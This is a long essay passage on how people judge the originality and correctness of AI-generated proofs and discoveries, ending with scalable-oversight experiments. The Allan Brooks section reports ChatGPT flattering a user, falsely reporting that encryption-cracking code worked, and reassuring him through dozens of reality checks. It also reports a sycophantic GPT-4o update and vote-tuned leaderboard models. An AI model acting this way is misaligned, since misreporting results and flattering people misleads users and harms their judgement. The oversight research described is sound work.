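One problem that the site's users accepted as newly solved was number 728, which asks when one product of factorials divides another. Tao reported in January 2026 that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved it "more or less autonomously", according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. Within days, Tao and other users had searched the literature and found similar results with similar proofs, but not this result. Tao warned that many of the Erdős problems had never been studied systematically. Failing to find an earlier solution is therefore better evidence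 that a result is new than that the problem was hard, because the problem may have stayed open only because few people tried it.

Another case that month showed how easily such a search can miss something. Problem 281, which Erdős and Ronald Graham posed in 1980, starts with an infinite list of whole numbers, called moduli, and a choice of one remainder for each. One crosses out every integer that leaves the chosen remainder when divided by the matching modulus. Erdős and Graham considered lists for which the integers left make up a vanishing share of all integers, whatever remainders are chosen. They asked whether, for any small share such as 1 percent, there must be a single point in the list by which every choice of remainders leaves less than that share.

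Neel Somani put the problem to GPT-5.2 Pro, which proved that the answer is yes. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that Tao called this "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI solving an open problem. Shortly afterwards, KoishiChan, a user of the site, noticed that two much older theorems already gave the answer.

The first result, by Rogers, is that for any finite list of moduli, choosing remainder 0 every time leaves the most integers. For example, with moduli 2 and 4, remainders 0 and 0 leave all the odd numbers, which are half of the integers, while remainders 0 and 1 leave only a quarter. So it is enough to solve the problem for remainder 0, and a theorem that Harold Davenport and Erdős published in 1936 does that.

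Tao could not find Rogers' theorem online, which may explain why few papers cite it and why AI tools missed it. Erdős apparently didn't know of it either, although he had proved the other half of the solution 44 years before he posed the problem. Tao reclassified the result on his public list of AI contributions, but noted that the model's proof was rather different from the older one. The answer was therefore not historically new, but the argument for it may have been, and asking only whether a model "solved an open problem" misses this distinction.

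Price's solution to problem 1196, in spring 2026, is the best case for originality among these. It concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Erdős gave each such set a score, the sum of

1 / (a × ln a)

over all its members a. The primes score about 1.64, which is the highest possible score. Erdős conjectured that if all the numbers in the set are very large, the maximum falls to 1. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University had proved in his doctoral thesis that the primes have the top score, but got stuck on this second conjecture, as others had before him.

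Liam Price, who is 23 and has no advanced training in mathematics, gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*, he didn't know the problem's history and thought only that the answer looked right. He sent the answer to Kevin Barreto, a second-year mathematics undergraduate, who saw that it was special and alerted experts.

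Lichtman and Tao could judge the proof's originality because they knew what others had tried. Tao said that everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard sequence of moves, and had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". The model instead used a formula that was well known in related areas but that nobody had thought to apply to this problem. Lichtman called the raw proof "quite poor" and said it took an expert to work out its argument. Little more than a week after Price posted the solution, Lichtman and Tao had shortened it and seen other possible uses for the method.

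This is much stronger evidence than a failed search, because specialists could identify the step where the model's approach diverged from theirs. It also shows that experts can recognise a good idea even when it is poorly written. Tao thought it was too early to judge the result's long-term significance. He also describes dozens of AI-generated proofs on the site, many of them probably correct, but no expert has volunteered to check and vouch for a substantial number of them. In several cases, the people who submitted the proofs said that they were not qualified to do so themselves.

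These cases are also selected successes. The Decoder describes a database by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven in which models' success rate on Erdős problems was only one to two percent in early 2026.

### Controlled tests and the measurement of novelty

Using problems whose answers nobody has published reduces the risk that an earlier solution is available. In the First Proof project, mathematicians contribute problems they have solved but never put online. In the first round, in February 2026, contestants had a week to produce proofs with their own models. But even the person who solved a problem may not know whether an answer is available. Martin Hairer, one of the organisers, had overlooked a partial proof of his problem that he had once put on his website and that an internet archive had kept.

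Most of the contestants lacked the expertise to check what their models wrote. Lauren Williams of Harvard University, another organiser, told Scientific American that a model would produce a confident solution 90 percent of the time. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto looked over many of these proofs and found most of them bogus.

In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves. Thirty experts refereed the 39 submissions without knowing where they came from, and each submission had two or three referees. Tao reports that for seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a proof that the referees considered essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. The referees also judged novelty, exposition and citations. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that these judgements are subjective, and that experts must repeat the work for every new system.

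Their own benchmark consists of 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026, each stated in Lean. A model must prove or disprove the statement, so grading needs no referee. Bloom chose problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. The published results include failures. With $300 to spend on each problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3 percent and the other four models solved none.

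Adamczewski and Bloom explain why solving an open problem doesn't show how new the solution is. A problem is open if nobody knows of a complete solution in the literature, but solutions often combine existing ideas and techniques, even if nobody has arranged them that way before. A famous problem can also be solved by a small change to a known method that everyone had missed. Experts may need a lot of time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaging of earlier work.

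The difficulty of a problem is therefore only a rough guide to how novel its solution is. Many of the Erdős problems that AI solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. Bloom considers the solutions to three others a watershed, because many papers had already made partial progress on those problems. One of the three is the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026. It concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

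### OpenAI's release of October 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers at once. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a *Quanta Magazine* report of 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt.

Buzzard sorted the release by how much a computer had checked. About 45 percent of the papers came with some Lean code. Three of the papers without it have since been retracted because of a sign error. Of the 290 theorems he counted as having Lean code, about 38 had code that did not even state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that has been open since 1960, but the main result in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code always covered the main theorem, but a reader who saw that a paper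 "came with Lean code" could easily have assumed that it did.

Buzzard had no reason to think that the remaining papers would fail his tests, but in mid-November many had still not undergone all of them. Some of the tests need little expertise. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading every Lean proof in the release and checking that each was internally consistent, without understanding any of them. A lay reader could not have ruled out errors of logic in hundreds of proofs by reading the papers. But McBurnett's check cannot show whether the theorem proved in Lean is the one the paper describes.

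Checking for novelty takes much longer. Gupta and Pruthi's experts often spent more than an hour looking for the source of one machine learning proposal. At an hour each, 722 papers would take one person about 18 working weeks, and no single person knows all the fields they cover. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) report in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that mathematicians' reactions ranged from excitement to frustration. The group, mostly Lean experts, is optimistic about AI but warns that rushing to put all of mathematics into formal language would probably do lasting damage.

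### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude over months of work. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean.

There was no paper. Alpöge said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and that the real figure was about 60,000 (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

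The Lean community and the developers of Mathlib, Lean's main library, certified the proof the next day. They had an advantage over anyone checking Axiom's classification theorem, because Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had carefully vetted. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code and that two independent tools matched its theorem to Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. This addresses the worry that a bug in Lean had let an error through.

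About three hours before this announcement, the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objected that no mathematician could confirm the proof with full certainty. That objection is now very weak, because it is hard to name a long proof that so many independent checks have confirmed so quickly. The association also objected that no person understood the proof or could reasonably claim responsibility for it, and the certification does not address that. A few days later, Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett).

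A second proof appeared on the same day, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months, and Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted it early because of Alpöge's announcement. According to Torres, Vakil added about eight hours later that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. About ninety people and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also found that the whole argument relied on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself. People could read this proof, unlike the correct one, but months of expert reading had not settled whether it was right, whereas the computer checks did so in days.

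By the end of November, several groups had made Alpöge's proof more accessible. The table, based on McBurnett's survey, compares the versions.

| Version | Length | Produced by |
|---|---|---|
| Original Lean proof | 17 million lines | Alpöge, with Claude |
| Shortened Lean proof | about 300,000 lines | Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, with Claude |
| Exposition | 265 pages | Claude, Codex and Gemini, directed by Michael Rubinstein |
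| Outline of the shortened proof | 45 pages | Michael Rubinstein |
| Readable account | 73 pages | Claude, directed by Jimmie Adriazola |

Adriazola identifies the steps in the account that are still taken on trust. Bartosz Naskręcki has also built an interactive map of the proof that links each part to the Lean code. The links matter because models drafted much of the exposition. Lean guarantees that the theorem is true, but not that a model's prose correctly explains why, so readers again have to judge a model's fluent text. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose reaction Torres also summarises, expects extracting the ideas to take years.

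Some AI-assisted mathematics does come with an explanation. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Tao ranked three results from that day by how "digested" they were. The first, on the Euler equations of fluid flow, had a readable proof. The second, on the Navier–Stokes equations, had a clear overall strategy but still needed a properly written paper. The Riemann proof came last. All three had Lean versions, so a computer could confirm each one, but people were at very different stages of learning from them.

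### The dispute over proofs nobody understands

In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue that an answer without an understandable proof does not solve a mathematical problem. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check step by step, from an intelligible one, whose ideas mathematicians can grasp and use. In the past, the two usually came together, because nobody could write an enormously complicated logical proof without first understanding why the theorem was true. Models can now produce logical proofs that are not intelligible.

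De Toffoli and Duede don't think understanding is enough either. William Thurston gave mathematicians a major insight into the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, but his incomplete proofs became an example of how a bold claim can slow a field's progress. They therefore require both kinds of proof for a solution.

In a later article on the Riemann proof, *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede add that an intelligible proof lets readers see that a theorem is true without taking anyone's word for it. The difference from Lean is smaller than this suggests, because anyone with a large enough computer can run the check, and mathematicians already rely on results from outside their expertise, as they acknowledge. Their argument is stronger on learning than on trust, because running a program doesn't teach anyone why the theorem is true.

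Tao reaches a similar conclusion in his lecture by asking what mathematicians want from solving problems. He starts with the goal of solving as many as possible, then adds that someone must verify each solution and explain it clearly, other mathematicians must absorb and accept it, and it must finally enter the standard theory of the field. He suggests that authors should publish a result only if they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it. In his view, a proof that no person can explain is incomplete, even after a formal check.

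Tao also describes how polished writing can mislead experts. Human authors tend to leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and these show readers where to slow down. A model may present routine and hard steps as equally easy. Tao adds that models often dwell on trivial points and pass quickly over the most original part, which makes anything new harder to find.

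An unexplained solution might even do harm. On 3 September 2026, five days before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, Tao (2026) warned that a mostly AI-generated solution could "contaminate" the problem as a source of further advances. Whether the equations can break down matters little to weather forecasters, who already know from experience how well their models work. Mathematicians valued the problem largely for the ideas they hoped to develop in solving it. Such harm would be a reason to regret how a solution was found, but it wouldn't make the solution less original.

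The computer scientist Mark Braverman argues in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026) that theorems matter because people value them, and that most have no direct practical use. Proving a hard theorem used to be a convenient sign that the work was important. Now that machines can prove such theorems in large numbers, mathematicians have to decide openly which questions are worth pursuing. Braverman compares this change to gold losing its value once someone learns to make it cheaply, in answer to critics who may say that mathematicians are changing the standard because machines have met it.

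He explains why a proof's importance can change, but a proof's novelty doesn't depend on what mathematicians now care about. An expert who called a proof unoriginal only because machines can produce many like it would be confusing importance with novelty.

Braverman also mentions mathematicians who put applications first. For them, truth and later use may be enough. For example, if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the standard estimate of the number of primes below 10⁴⁰, about 1.1 × 10³⁸, is wrong by less than 4 × 10²⁰. Anyone can now rely on that figure without reading the proof. Number theorists have also proved many other results by assuming the hypothesis, and they no longer need to assume it.

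This is a good case for the value of the theorem, but a weaker one for calling the proof an insight. An insight has to be new, correct, non-obvious and useful beyond the case at hand, but nobody has to have read it. Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859, so any insight must be among the ideas in the proof. Early evidence suggests that some of these ideas are useful elsewhere. McBurnett reports that within ten days Axiom had extended the method to a wider version of the hypothesis for whole families of number systems, although the extension still depends on three published theorems.

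It is much less clear how new the ideas are. In March 2026, Tao expected a proof of such a problem to require either new mathematics or a link between fields that nobody had connected. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that mathematicians have so far found nothing in the proof that amounts to a new kind of mathematics. Zador is not a mathematician and mapped the proof automatically, but the number theorist Filippo Nuccio also said that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The proof's originality may therefore lie in how it combines known theories, and experts will have to understand those combinations before they can tell which are new.

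## Supposed discoveries and user ratings in everyday use

Liam Price could not tell how original GPT-5.4 Pro's proof was, but he knew someone who saw that it mattered and alerted specialists. Many people who think a chatbot has helped them make a discovery don't know anyone like that, so they ask the chatbot to assess it.

### Allan Brooks and chronoarithmics

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter from outside Toronto, came to believe he had found a formula that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He had developed it over 21 days, in 300 hours of conversation with ChatGPT. He gave the New York Times the full transcript, which contained 90,000 words from him and more than a million from ChatGPT. DT Next also published the newspaper's account, as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*.

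Brooks began the conversation by asking ChatGPT to explain pi, after his eight-year-old son showed him a video about it. They moved on to number theory and physics. When Brooks remarked that current methods seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, thinks the replies changed at this point from mostly accurate to flattering. ChatGPT soon described a vague idea of his about numbers and time as "revolutionary". Eight hours after his first question, Brooks, who had not finished high school, asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT said no and listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world.

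Within days the idea had a name, chronoarithmics, and supposed uses in logistics, astronomy and cryptography. Brooks wanted proof, so ChatGPT wrote programs meant to crack standard encryption. They made little progress, but ChatGPT reported success. It then told him to warn people, so he contacted security agencies in Canada and the United States. Only a mathematician at a US federal agency replied, asking for proof. ChatGPT described the others' silence as a sign of how serious the findings were.

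Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and each reply reassured him. He finally described the discovery to Google's Gemini, which estimated the chance that it was real at close to zero. He confronted ChatGPT with this estimate, and after a long exchange it replied that the discovery was not real.

Terence Tao, who looked at the formulas for the newspaper, found that they mixed up the technical and informal meanings of words, which a mathematician would take as a warning. Brooks didn't know enough mathematics to notice this. Tao also said that chatbots' long, polished replies, often in numbered lists, look rigorous.

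A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the conversation saw signs of a manic episode, but Brooks's therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Illness probably does not fully explain his belief in the discovery, because several of his friends believed in it too.

### Asking again and asking elsewhere

A chatbot's reply depends on everything earlier in the conversation. Toner compares chatbots to improvising actors, who build on the scene so far. By the time Brooks asked for most of his reality checks, the conversation was a story about a great discovery, and confirmation of the discovery fitted that story.

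A hypothetical example shows how weak such confirmation is as evidence. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 supposed discoveries is real, and that a chatbot in a flattering conversation confirms 99 percent of the real ones and 98 percent of the false ones. Fifty independent confirmations would raise the chance that a discovery is real only to about 1 in 600, and these confirmations are not independent, because they all depend on the same conversation.

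The New York Times tested whether other chatbots would have done better. It gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts of fewer than 20 messages from different points in Brooks's conversation and had them write the next reply. Both went along with the supposed breakthrough much as ChatGPT had. The test was small and informal, but it suggests that Gemini gave Brooks a better answer because he described the whole story in his first message, not because it was better at judging the claim. A new conversation with ChatGPT may not have this advantage, because ChatGPT can draw on a user's earlier conversations unless the user turns the feature off.

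The LessWrong writer eggsyntax wrote a guide for people in Brooks's position, *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* (2025). Its warning signs include a long conversation in which the model confirms that the idea is important, new terminology, a mixture of several fields, and a user who has never published in any of them. The model may also have told the user that their doubts are a sign that the idea is valid.

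The guide's first check is to give a written summary to a leading model that has never discussed the idea, with its memory turned off. The guide advises users to decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer, and not to reveal that the work is their own. In the suggested prompt, the user asks how valid and how new the project is, and mentions that people do real research with models and that others have been fooled. Eggsyntax warns against showing a critical answer to the original model, which will probably explain it away. The new model may also start agreeing with the user once a longer conversation reveals what they hope to hear.

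A fresh model's rejection is more informative than its approval. If the model confirms 90 percent of real discoveries and 10 percent of false ones, its approval raises a 1 in 1,000 chance that a discovery is real to only about 1 in 110. The model may also miss earlier work. The blog post *We are in the era of Science Slop* describes showing Gemini 3.0 a paper written with GPT. Gemini called it a breakthrough, then reversed its verdict as soon as the blogger pointed out the prior work. A fresh conversation removes the flattering history but doesn't supply a missing source, and a verdict that changes so quickly may only reflect the latest message. Eggsyntax later planned to stop recommending Gemini for the check because it flattered users too readily, even with the guide's prompt.

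The second check is to turn the idea into a specific prediction, record it publicly, and run an experiment that could prove it wrong. The third step, which should wait until then, is to write a short account and ask others for feedback. One commenter objected that plenty of good science involves no new hypothesis or experiment, and suggested asking whether the person knows the current state of the field. Eggsyntax largely agreed, but feared that people who had been fooled would use any exception as an excuse. That fear seems justified, since one reader recognised their own project in the warning signs, felt crushed, and still half-convinced themselves that the guide didn't apply to them.

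Outside experts can recognise misused terms and often know what others have tried. They can also ask for a result that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. If Brooks's method could break standard encryption, he could have used it to read a message someone else had encrypted, without being given the key. Trying this would have shown him, without any mathematics, that the method didn't work.

### Scientists' reports from early 2025

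Specialists were also reporting new ideas from models. The AI researcher Cole Wyeth had written on LessWrong that language models had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights" in any area of science. Demski thought this might be wrong, and the two asked for counterexamples in *Have LLMs Generated Novel Insights?*

One reply cited the immunologist Derya Unutmaz, who works on T cells, the immune cells that many new cancer treatments rely on. In solid tumours, T cells often become exhausted and stop working. Unutmaz asked OpenAI's o1-pro for ways to study this in 3D-printed tumour tissue, and suggested drawing on Battle Royale games, in which players fight until one is left. The ninth idea in the output was to expose the cells to steadily harder challenges, with attention to the time between them, because current therapies might be exhausting T cells by stimulating them too often.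 Unutmaz wrote that earlier models' ideas were better than most doctoral students', though he could have had most of them himself, and that o1-pro's ideas left him in awe.

Unutmaz was well qualified to judge whether the idea was plausible and whether a good student would have thought of it. He called the attention to timing a first, but he was comparing o1-pro with other models, not with the literature. The game analogy was his own. Part of the biology was already known. Weber and colleagues had reported in *Transient rest restores functionality in exhausted CAR-T cells through epigenetic remodeling* (2021) that a pause in stimulation can revive exhausted T cells. Nobody could tell without an experiment whether the new proposal would work. Unutmaz had also tested OpenAI's models before their release, and one commenter called him overly enthusiastic about AI.

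Unlike Unutmaz, the chemist in Demski's anecdote could tell whether the model's advice worked, because his failing synthesis succeeded once he followed it. That doesn't establish that the model explained the failure correctly, since a change can help for another reason. He searched for an earlier source of the idea and found none, but this is weak evidence that it was new, because chemists don't publish every small fix they make in the laboratory. He had thought the idea so ordinary that someone must already have written it down, so even if it was new, it may have been too obvious to count as an insight. Demski had heard the story second-hand, so nobody could question the chemist.

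The best-documented report concerned Google's AI co-scientist, a system of language models that proposes and ranks hypotheses. After years of study, José Penadés of Imperial College London and his colleagues had found that certain pieces of DNA can spread between species of bacteria by taking tails from different viruses and using them to enter new hosts. Penadés asked the co-scientist how this DNA spreads, and two days later its top-ranked hypothesis matched the team's finding. The BBC's *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years* reported that the team's hypothesis had not appeared anywhere else.

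It later emerged that the team had given the system its own 2023 paper, which already reported that these pieces of DNA take virus tails to spread. The researchers then believed that the DNA could use only the tails of viruses infecting the same cell. They later discovered that it can also pick up tails floating outside the cell. The co-scientist may have got the right answer by overlooking the supposed restriction that had held the researchers back. Penadés said that everything had been published, but in separate pieces, and that the system had put them together.

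Penadés could judge the hypothesis's correctness better than almost anyone, because he had the experimental results. It was harder for him to see how much his own materials hinted at the answer, since people easily overlook hints to an answer they already know. The match was probably not luck. Commenters on Demski's post understood that the system had returned five hypotheses, and a chance match would have come first only one time in five. However, it is misleading to compare the system's two days with the researchers' many years. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025) describes a question that took years to resolve by experiment, and the system did no experiments.

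The hypothesis was not historically new either, because the team already had it. The case is good evidence that a model could combine published findings into a correct hypothesis, which is close to what the team claimed. Penadés's colleague Tiago Costa spoke of AI's potential to "synthesise all the available evidence" (Levey, *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*).

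Wyeth's claim was already open to dispute when he made it. One reply to Demski cited FunSearch, a 2023 Google DeepMind system in which a model wrote millions of programs. A few of these programs built a set of 512 points in eight dimensions with no three in a line, and mathematicians already had some interest in such sets. Another commenter answered that the model was only one part of a larger search system.

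Wyeth accepted that a proof of any open conjecture would count, provided that nobody had made up the conjecture for that purpose. By this standard, the computer-checked proofs of 2026 have refuted his claim. Some sceptics in 2025 were suspicious because the excited reports came from medicine and chemistry, where ideas are hard to test, and not from mathematics. The strongest evidence against these sceptics has since come from mathematics. But the proofs don't make the early reports more convincing, because they don't show that Unutmaz's idea was new or that it worked.

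### Votes on a public website

Public voting sites collect judgements from far more people than the few unusual users behind individual reports. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, a user asks a question, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site ranks the models by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the votes. This formula is also common in reward models.

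In August 2024 the site's researchers introduced "style control", described in their post *Does Style Matter?* It adds a term for style to the formula:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A) − c × d))

Here d is how much more of a feature, such as length, reply A has than reply B. The feature's effect on votes, c, is estimated from the votes themselves. The scores r then rank the models as if their replies had the same style. For example, if c × d for length is 0.25, the longer reply wins 56 percent of votes between two otherwise equal models.

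The researchers adjusted the ranking for the length of replies and for the number of headings, lists and bold passages. Length had by far the largest effect. After this, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose, so some models had ranked higher partly because of how their replies looked. But it's unclear from votes alone whether users were wrong to prefer longer replies, because a longer reply may also contain a better explanation. The adjustment also leaves out most kinds of flattery, because it covers only features that a program can count.

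A dispute in April 2025 showed what a developer could gain by aiming for votes. Meta announced its model Llama 4 Maverick with a score of 1417 on LMArena, which put it in second place. Meta had tuned the version on the site for conversation, and it was an experimental version, not the one that people could download. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could read the replies. Many of the experimental version's replies were long, chatty and full of emojis. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it.

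Style control moved the experimental version only from second to fifth place, so the features the site counted explain little of the gap between the two versions. Tone may explain more, but the versions could also have differed in answer quality.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before the release. LMArena disputed parts of the paper, but the statistical concern is sound because the highest of many scores tends to be partly luck. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a typical error of 10 points, the top scorer would appear about 20 points better than it was until new votes corrected its score.

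### The GPT-4o update that users liked

OpenAI had a similar problem that month with ratings from its own users. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

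OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

Before the release, OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend a lot of time with each model, said that its behaviour felt slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. No test measured sycophancy directly. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' concerns because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

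Users rated individual replies, while testers could judge the model's behaviour across many. A thumbs-up shows that the user welcomed one reply, and a single supportive reply may be perfectly appropriate. A tester who has read hundreds of replies can notice that the model supports nearly everything. Adding more users to the trial would have made the average rating more precise but would not have revealed this pattern.

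The episode is weaker evidence that expert impressions are reliable in general. OpenAI did not say how many testers had doubts, or how often testers have doubts about models that turn out to be fine. If testers object to half of all new models, one correct objection is little evidence that their impressions are reliable. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, says that odd models are common in development and that it can be very hard to say what is wrong with them. OpenAI has since promised to let such impressions block a release even when the figures look good, and to test for sycophancy directly.

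Withdrawing the update did not solve the wider problem. Brooks began his conversation about pi on 6 May, about a week after OpenAI restored the earlier version.

### More papers than moderators can read

The reader who half-convinced themselves that eggsyntax's guide didn't apply to them wrote to experts and got no reply. They decided to prepare the work for peer review, because reviewers would have to make a serious attempt to evaluate it. This plan is reasonable for one person, but when many people follow it, they compete for the same few reviewers.

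The effect is visible at arXiv, the largest server for preprints, which are papers shared before peer review. Its volunteer moderators don't review papers in full, but they can reject work that lacks originality or significance. According to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, when submissions led to almost 9,000 support requests. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month and three under consideration at a time.

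Boboris says that AI has removed the practical limit on how fast people could write papers. She calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Gault (2026) reports that arXiv complained of "thin papers of narrow scope", single studies split into several papers, and dense papers written by AI. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors was taking up much of the moderators' time with low-quality work, which could delay good papers for days or weeks.

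Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions nevertheless rose to a record 42,152 in October, 4 percent more than in September. One month is too short to judge the cap, because the number might have risen further without it, and the total doesn't measure whether the papers got better or worse. But the work of evaluating them did not shrink. Spending five minutes on each October submission would take about 22 people working full-time for the month. Spending an hour on each, roughly the time Gupta and Pruthi's experts needed to look for the source of one idea, would take more than 260.

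In a blog post drafted with Claude, Avasthi (2026) argues that the cap ties the pace of science to how much volunteers have time to read. She also thinks it is poorly targeted, because it counts only the person who submits a paper. Members of a group producing worthless papers can take turns submitting, while a laboratory with three finished papers has to wait. She would rather have software check whether a paper's statistics follow from its data, and would give faster treatment to authors who supply their data, code and a record of how they used AI. These measures could catch many errors and invented results, but they would be less useful for detecting unoriginal work, because a paper with sound statistics and a complete record can still repeat an old idea.

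Rejected papers count towards the limit, but papers that authors withdraw before they appear do not. Authors therefore have a reason to judge their work more strictly before submitting it. The limit may work for researchers who know their field, but it is unlikely to stop someone whose chatbot has assured them fifty times that their discovery is real.

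## Trials of methods that help people judge stronger models

arXiv's limit reduces the amount of work that reaches its moderators. Researchers have also looked for ways to help people judge each piece of work better, even when a model knows more about it than they do. To test such a method, they need evaluators who can't reliably judge the answers alone, and someone else who knows which answers are right.

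### The sandwiching design

Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed an experiment in which researchers choose a task that a model could do better than one group of people but not as well as another, so that its ability is sandwiched between theirs. The less capable group then tries to get expert-level work out of the model. For example, people who can't program might supervise a model that writes short programs, or people who know English but little French might supervise a translation model. They can use other models to explain technical terms, split a problem among many people, or try any other method that the researchers want to test.

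Experts supply the ground truth, but Cotra agreed with a commenter that they should take no part in the training, because the experiment imitates a future in which no person is more capable than the model. If a method repeatedly lets non-experts match experts, that is some reason to trust it where no experts exist.

Wentworth's worry about commissioning work one doesn't understand applies here too. Another comment gives the example of a business owner who needs a contract but knows no law, and predicts that an owner with legal training would get a much better contract.

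One commenter suggested creating the gap artificially by giving people who could do a task too little time or withholding some of the facts from them. This takes few resources, and several of the trials below did it.

### Conversation with an unreliable model

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried the simplest method, letting people talk to the model. They used a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model and two sets of four-option questions. MMLU consists largely of exam questions, from high school to professional level. QuALITY, which Wen and colleagues also used, contains questions about long stories. The model had the whole story, while participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read it. They used answer keys in place of the experts.

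| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model did with its best prompting. Some asked it about each option in a fresh conversation to see whether its answers were consistent. On QuALITY, they asked it for quotations and looked them up in the story.

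The experiment was very small, with five people on each task. Bowman and colleagues left out the best performer on each task because both had beaten the model without help. The researchers also revealed the right answer after every question, which would be impossible for questions that only the model could answer. Participants probably learned little from this, because their accuracy rose by only 0.7 percentage points between the first and second halves of the work.

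The model also raised people's average confidence, from 54 to 80 percent on MMLU and from 38 to 75 percent on QuALITY. When the four participants' combined vote on an MMLU question reached the maximum confidence of 99 percent, it was right only 81 percent of the time.

### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

People could have achieved these results without judging the model's answers, by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer on the rest because it was usually right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports some evidence of this in Bowman's data, where longer questioning went with more mistakes. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a replication by Bowman's team, the figures were 3.6 and 5.8.

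This correlation is weak evidence by itself, because a hard question probably leads to both a longer conversation and a mistake. But a rough calculation supports the explanation. If people know a share k of the answers and guess among four options on the rest, they score

k + (1 − k) / 4

A score of 57.2 percent means that they knew about 43 percent of the answers. If they copied the model on the other 57 percent, and it was right on 57.2 percent of those, they would score

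0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.76

That is almost exactly the 75.4 percent they achieved. The calculation assumes that people recognise what they know, and that the model does equally well on questions they know and questions they don't.

On QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72 percent, a little below the actual 76.8 percent. Recchia and colleagues also found no link between a conversation's length and its result on QuALITY. Checking quotations against the story may have helped, though with four participants the difference could be due to chance.

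This strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't. The more a model knows, the less they can add.

### Two studies with unfamiliar questions

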